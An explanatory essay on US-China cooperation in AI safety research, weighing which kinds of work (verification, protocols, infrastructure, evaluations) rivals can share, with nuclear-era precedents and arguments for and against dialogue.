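Cooperation on AI safety has done better than most joint research, as measured by the number of meetings. The American and Chinese governments had no dedicated talks on AI before 2024. They have since held at least two discussions, agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons and promised a channel for incidents. The main expert dialogues also continued despite the accusations, although surveys and publication data show that many ordinary collaborations ended.

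There are good reasons to expect safety talks to withstand espionage accusations better than joint research does. Officials on both sides can defend the talks as serving their own country's interests, which is harder to do for a joint paper on computer vision. A dialogue also needs only a few dozen senior people, who can usually ignore a discouraging email from a university's compliance office more safely than a doctoral student who depends on a visa and a supervisor's grant.

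Counting meetings overstates cooperation, because most of what the American and Chinese governments have achieved is coordination rather than joint work. Their testing bodies have not announced a joint test like the one the American and British institutes carried out. Joint testing with China never really began, so it can hardly have declined.

It is not known what has happened to cooperation on ordinary safety research papers. It may have followed the rest of AI, where joint work has not kept pace with the field's growth. Safety researchers apply for the same visas and grants as their colleagues, and a rule aimed at an institution, like the listing of the Beijing Academy, covers its safety team along with everyone else who works there.

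## Which safety research can rivals share without giving away secrets?

Tests of dangerous abilities are among the hardest kinds of AI safety research for rivals to share. According to Bucknall and colleagues, rivals can more safely work together on written safety procedures or on ways to check each other's claims about AI.

### Four ways a joint project can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues judge each kind of research by four risks. One is that a joint project could make AI more capable in general. A country might object to this even if both partners gained equally, because it wants the new ability for itself or thinks nobody should have it yet.

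Another risk is that the project helps the rival more than the leading country. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some scale and the rival's score 90. If joint work adds 2 points to the leader's score and 10 to the rival's, both improve, but the leader's advantage shrinks from 10 points to 2.

A project can also expose secrets that are not about AI. For example, to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak. Finally, a partner could abuse its access, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

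Safety research can make models more capable because a model that does what people want is also a better product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to give answers that score well. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following ordinary instructions. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

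The method works for whatever values the trainer chooses. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, points out that a developer could use it to promote freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology. The basic method has long been public, so rivals now have to decide whether to share improvements to it.

Other safety research can have less predictable benefits. Scientists study the inner workings of models mainly to check whether they are safe, but RAND notes that their discoveries have occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

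### How four areas of research compare

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research on each risk.

| Area | Makes AI more capable in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: written procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
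| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations: testing what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

No rating is higher than moderate, and the researchers do not advise rivals to avoid any of the four areas. The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements. Some of the researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, also take part in dialogues with Chinese scientists and may be more optimistic than a counter-intelligence officer. The researchers did not try to measure how useful cooperation in each area would be, so the safest area is not necessarily the best choice.

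Rivals could share protocols that specify, for example, which tests a developer should run before releasing a model or what counts as an AI incident. Sharing them carries little risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know, but for the same reason they may not make models much safer. A shared definition of an incident would be more valuable, since the warning channel that Washington and Beijing promised in September 2026 will need one.

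Standards for protecting model weights are more awkward to share. Both governments want to keep criminals from stealing powerful models, and they could agree on general security requirements without revealing their own defences. But each may also want its spies to be able to steal the other's models, which better security would make harder.

Verification research is well suited to sharing because verification checks a claim already made. If a company says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verifier needs to confirm or refute that statement but doesn't need to discover everything else about the model. Measuring how much computing power went into a training run also doesn't make the model any better.

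Inspectors might incidentally see sensitive things, such as a data centre's security systems. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. AI inspectors could use an instrument that reports only total computing use. A dishonest partner might build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. That should work better for software than for chips, which few people can examine.

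Shared infrastructure is riskier because a partner could use it for almost anything, including running a weapons project on computers meant for safety research. General software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect, carries less risk.

### Why weapons tests are hard to share

A good test of whether a model has a dangerous ability contains expert knowledge. Suppose a biologist writes questions to find out whether a model could help someone make a deadly pathogen. She has to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and a rival who read her questions would learn which steps those are.

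Testers also have to get the best performance they can out of a model, or they may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The same techniques can make models more capable outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and is now part of the standing instructions for some reasoning models.

A test can also help developers build the ability it measures. Someone who wants a model that can break into computer networks could use a cyberattack test to measure progress, or even to train the model. Rivals can more easily share tests for false or biased answers, and they may need each other's help to test models in different languages.

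### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

Supporters of cooperation often cite a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. It did so because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

Bucknall and colleagues say the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. RAND puts more weight on earlier contacts between American and Soviet experts, and says a lack of such contacts later hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. Both factors may have mattered, but they suggest different policies. Governments should look for simple safeguards to share if simplicity was decisive, or start talking before they have anything specific to exchange if contacts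 were.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study of these cases by Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. He found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

Many AI safeguards are closer to the complex kind. A government could recommend that two people approve any AI agent's access to a weapons system without revealing anything about its models. But it could not fully explain a safeguard built into a model without discussing how the developer trained the model. Training with human feedback also makes models more useful, whereas the locks did not make bombs more powerful.

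A safeguard can encourage its owner to take more risks even if it doesn't make a technology more powerful. According to RAND, American officials feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, an army might put AI in charge of more weapons once it seemed reliable.

### Two nuclear explosions to test the instruments

Another precedent is research that the United States and the Soviet Union did together. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they could not agree on how to check compliance. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. The Soviets preferred seismic instruments like those that record earthquakes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

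In 1988, American and Soviet scientists together measured one explosion in Nevada in August and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The American explosion cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the instruments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. President Reagan said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX, the American method, was effective and did not intrude on other secrets, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). He was promoting his own government's method, but the experiments helped break the deadlock, and the two countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

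The scientists also got to know each other. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought personal contact with American nuclear physicists was the main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

An AI version could be much cheaper. Each country could train a small, unimportant model, let the other's inspectors estimate how much computing power the training used, and then reveal the true figure. Both sides would learn whether the measuring method worked without having to show their best models.

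The comparison has limits. A large underground explosion shakes the ground whether or not the government admits to it, whereas a company can hide a training run among the other work in its data centres. Observers can also learn a good deal about a weapon from the size of its explosion. Computing power is a rougher guide to what a model can do, because better methods let developers get more from the same chips. The nuclear experiment also depended on a political thaw that began only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

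Private scientists acted before governments agreed. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet academician Evgeny Velikhov led a project to show that seismic monitoring could verify a ban on all but small nuclear tests, according to CNDSI's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*.

### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks the United States and China can make progress without binding agreements. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. They would share some information about new threats and about ways to find and reduce dangerous abilities.

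Sheehan accepts that some of this information would also make models more capable. He says that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The percentages are only illustrative, since there is no agreed scale for safety.

The benefit of making a rival's model safer depends on how much more the rival then uses it. Suppose "25% safer" means that each use of the model is 25% less likely to cause a serious accident. The total danger falls unless the rival responds by using the model at least a third more often (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). Sheehan's bargain therefore looks good for a chatbot that already has hundreds of millions of users, but less so for a military system that generals had considered too unreliable to use.

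Sheehan also wants talks to show each government how seriously the other takes AI risks. Without information about the other side's precautions, each will tend to assume that its rival is taking none and feel pressure to cut corners too. American officials can't simply believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but experts can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. Sheehan distinguishes this confidence in the other side's understanding from trust in its intentions.

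He insists that the United States should not loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. He says a government that tests its models only as a concession to another country will do so half-heartedly, and that Washington should walk away if that is all Beijing wants. China could also drop its safety measures after receiving the chips, which the United States could not easily get back.

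MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) build on Sheehan's idea in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They also want the talks to exclude disputes over China's open models and its access to the best American models. They contrast their approach with that of Chris McGuire, who advocates "maximum pressure" on chips and wants agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's.

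The parallel approach works best when safety is clearly in a developer's own interest. It helps less if safety requires a country to slow down and risk falling behind. Sheehan acknowledges that it may not be enough. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that neither government agreed to slow anything down at the September summit. Some Chinese officials distrust the motives of Americans who propose a slowdown. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated one that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

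### The case against cooperation

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argue that China has abused cooperation before. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), they cite a 2006 agreement that put a reactor design from the American company Westinghouse at the centre of China's nuclear power programme. They say that organisations tied to the Chinese government stole Westinghouse's technical data over the following decade, and that by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They expect Beijing to offer cooperation on AI safety in return for American technology and then break its promises.

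The Westinghouse case is a good argument against sharing valuable technology, but a weaker one against safety talks. The company was supplying reactors, but officials can discuss how to report an AI accident without giving anyone a model. American prosecutors also alleged in 2014 that Chinese military hackers had stolen designs from Westinghouse's computers. If so, keeping engineers out of meetings would not have stopped the hackers, although the company's business in China may have made it a target.

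Spies can still learn a great deal from a meeting about safety. An engineer who keeps asking about one kind of failure may reveal that her own laboratory has not solved it. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, sees this as a reason for dialogue. Chow reports that she asked how Washington could understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", if it stopped talking. Her argument will reassure only the side that expects to learn more. RAND more usefully suggests avoiding the most sensitive technical subjects and discussing topics such as risk management and incident reporting.

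Sceptics also warn that nobody can check whether countries keep their promises about AI. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, gives two historical examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, but Japan withdrew in 1934 after its rivals had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. The institute argues that AI is even harder to monitor because it has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

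This is a strong argument against a treaty that would leave the honest side exposed. Verification research may eventually weaken it, but the methods are still immature. Sheehan's plan largely avoids the problem because neither country would give up anything based on the other's promise. The R Street Institute also favours talks, as long as they do not lead to binding limits on American companies.

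Outsiders can check some Chinese safety claims without Beijing's permission. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, recommends judging the country's safety promises against observable failures. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and see whether it refuses dangerous requests. This test doesn't work for models that companies keep private, which may be the most capable.

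The hardest objection to answer is that the side with stronger safety research would share more than it receives. In January 2025 RAND judged that the United States clearly led China in technical safety research. Chinese scientists would probably make most of the same discoveries eventually, but a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress sped up.

Sheehan replies that the next advance in safety may come from China, and that Americans could learn from its experience of regulating AI. In early 2025, China's rules already required developers to report incidents, while Americans were still discussing how to design a reporting system. These lessons may be less valuable than a new technical method, so the exchange could still be unequal.

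The leader may accept an unequal exchange because a Chinese accident could harm Americans too. That risk is a good reason to share a safeguard that adds little to a model's abilities, but it does not justify sharing one that would also help China's armed forces catch up. No general rule can settle the cases in between.

### Working together at a distance

Publishing research is the simplest way to share it, because scientists don't have to investigate each partner and the exemption for fundamental research usually keeps the work outside American export controls. But publication doesn't suit weapons tests or any other test that has to stay private to be useful.

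A neutral host can make it easier for people to meet. Singapore holds an international scientific exchange on AI safety, where scientists identify research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where rivals could benefit from cooperation. It cites Bucknall and colleagues, although they considered evaluations harder to share. Chinese scientists don't need American visas to meet in Singapore, but the host can't control what people reveal, and some Chinese engineers still need permission to travel.

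Scientists can also start with subjects that involve few secrets, such as terminology. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have published three reports on it. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare their countries' rules for advanced AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

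The two countries could go further by agreeing on how to run a test and then each testing its own models on its own premises. They could first test the same open model and compare scores to check that they were applying the method in the same way. Chinese and Western methods are already growing more alike. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations show "closer convergence" with American and British ones. A country could still lie about its results, so this arrangement is better for improving safety than for enforcing an agreement.

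Secure computing might solve part of that problem. One side would supply a secret test and the other a secret model, and a protected computer would release only the score. Bucknall and colleagues say early trials suggest that such systems can keep test data private. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and Beijing has accused Nvidia of selling chips with possible backdoors.

Any of these arrangements also depends on who takes part. MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks in 2024 while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade and politics. They want both countries to send senior officials along with people who understand the technology. The officials also need agencies at home that can test models and act on what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic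 Complexities* warns that without such agencies, an endorsement from the two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process".
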